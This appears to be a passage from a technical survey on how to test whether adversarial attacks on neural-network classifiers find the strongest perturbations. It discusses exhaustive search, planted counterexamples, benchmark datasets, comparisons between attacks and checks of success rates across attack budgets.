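**Exhaustive search on small instances.** An attacker can freeze all but 20 items of a real input and allow at most five changes. This leaves 21,700 candidates, few enough to test one by one. If the attack misses the best candidate, its search or projection has a flaw. An attack that finds the best one every time may still fail when it has to choose among thousands of items.

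One can also plant a known harmful input in a test case. *SoundnessBench* (2024) describes networks trained to misclassify chosen inputs while resisting attacks elsewhere, which hides the chosen inputs from ordinary searches. The 206 hidden counterexamples exposed errors in three verifiers, including α,β-CROWN, that had "proved" false properties.

The 2026 competition included 60 problems of this type. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 45 of them, while a simple tool that searched with PGD found none. The designers built the networks to defeat PGD, so this failure rate is not typical, but it shows that PGD can miss every known counterexample in a set of problems. The same tool did better on the logical formulas, finding counterexamples for 34 of the 50 that had one.

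An attack that misses a planted solution is certainly not optimal. Finding the planted solution is weaker evidence, because planted solutions may be easier to find than natural ones. A more harmful input may also exist unless the construction proves that the planted one is the worst.

As another kind of test case, Marro and Lombardi have published their solver's closest adversarial examples as the dataset UG100, so that others can compare a new attack with the true minimum. It covers only small image networks with continuous pixel values.

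Researchers can compare several attacks, as *AttackBench* does, but agreement between them is informative only if they have different weaknesses. Marro and Lombardi found that three well-chosen attacks predicted the true minimum distance almost as well as all seven, and that leaving out the two simplest made almost no difference.

Zarzecki and Arabas compared seven general-purpose optimisers, including evolutionary algorithms and methods modelled on animal behaviour. All seven almost always failed when each pixel of a CIFAR10 image could change by at most 0.01. This is weak evidence that the classifier was robust, because none of the optimisers used gradients, and a gradient attack might have succeeded easily. Success also depended on settings, as one optimiser almost never succeeded until the researchers changed the weight of a penalty on large changes.

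The true success rate cannot fall as the budget grows. If the measured rate falls, as it does in Yu and colleagues' results, the attack has missed successful inputs that the budget allowed.

This comparison is better made for each input than for the average. Suppose an attack fools the model on inputs 1 to 5 with a budget of ten changes, and on inputs 4 to 9 with a budget of 20. The total rises from five to six, which looks normal, but the attack with the larger budget has missed successful changes to inputs 1, 2 and 3. At least nine inputs are therefore vulnerable at the larger budget.

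An attack can avoid such failures by starting each search from the best result for the previous budget and keeping the most harmful input it has seen. Its success rate then can't fall as the budget grows, so the check is no longer informative. Even without this change, an attack that misses the same vulnerable inputs at every budget will pass the check.
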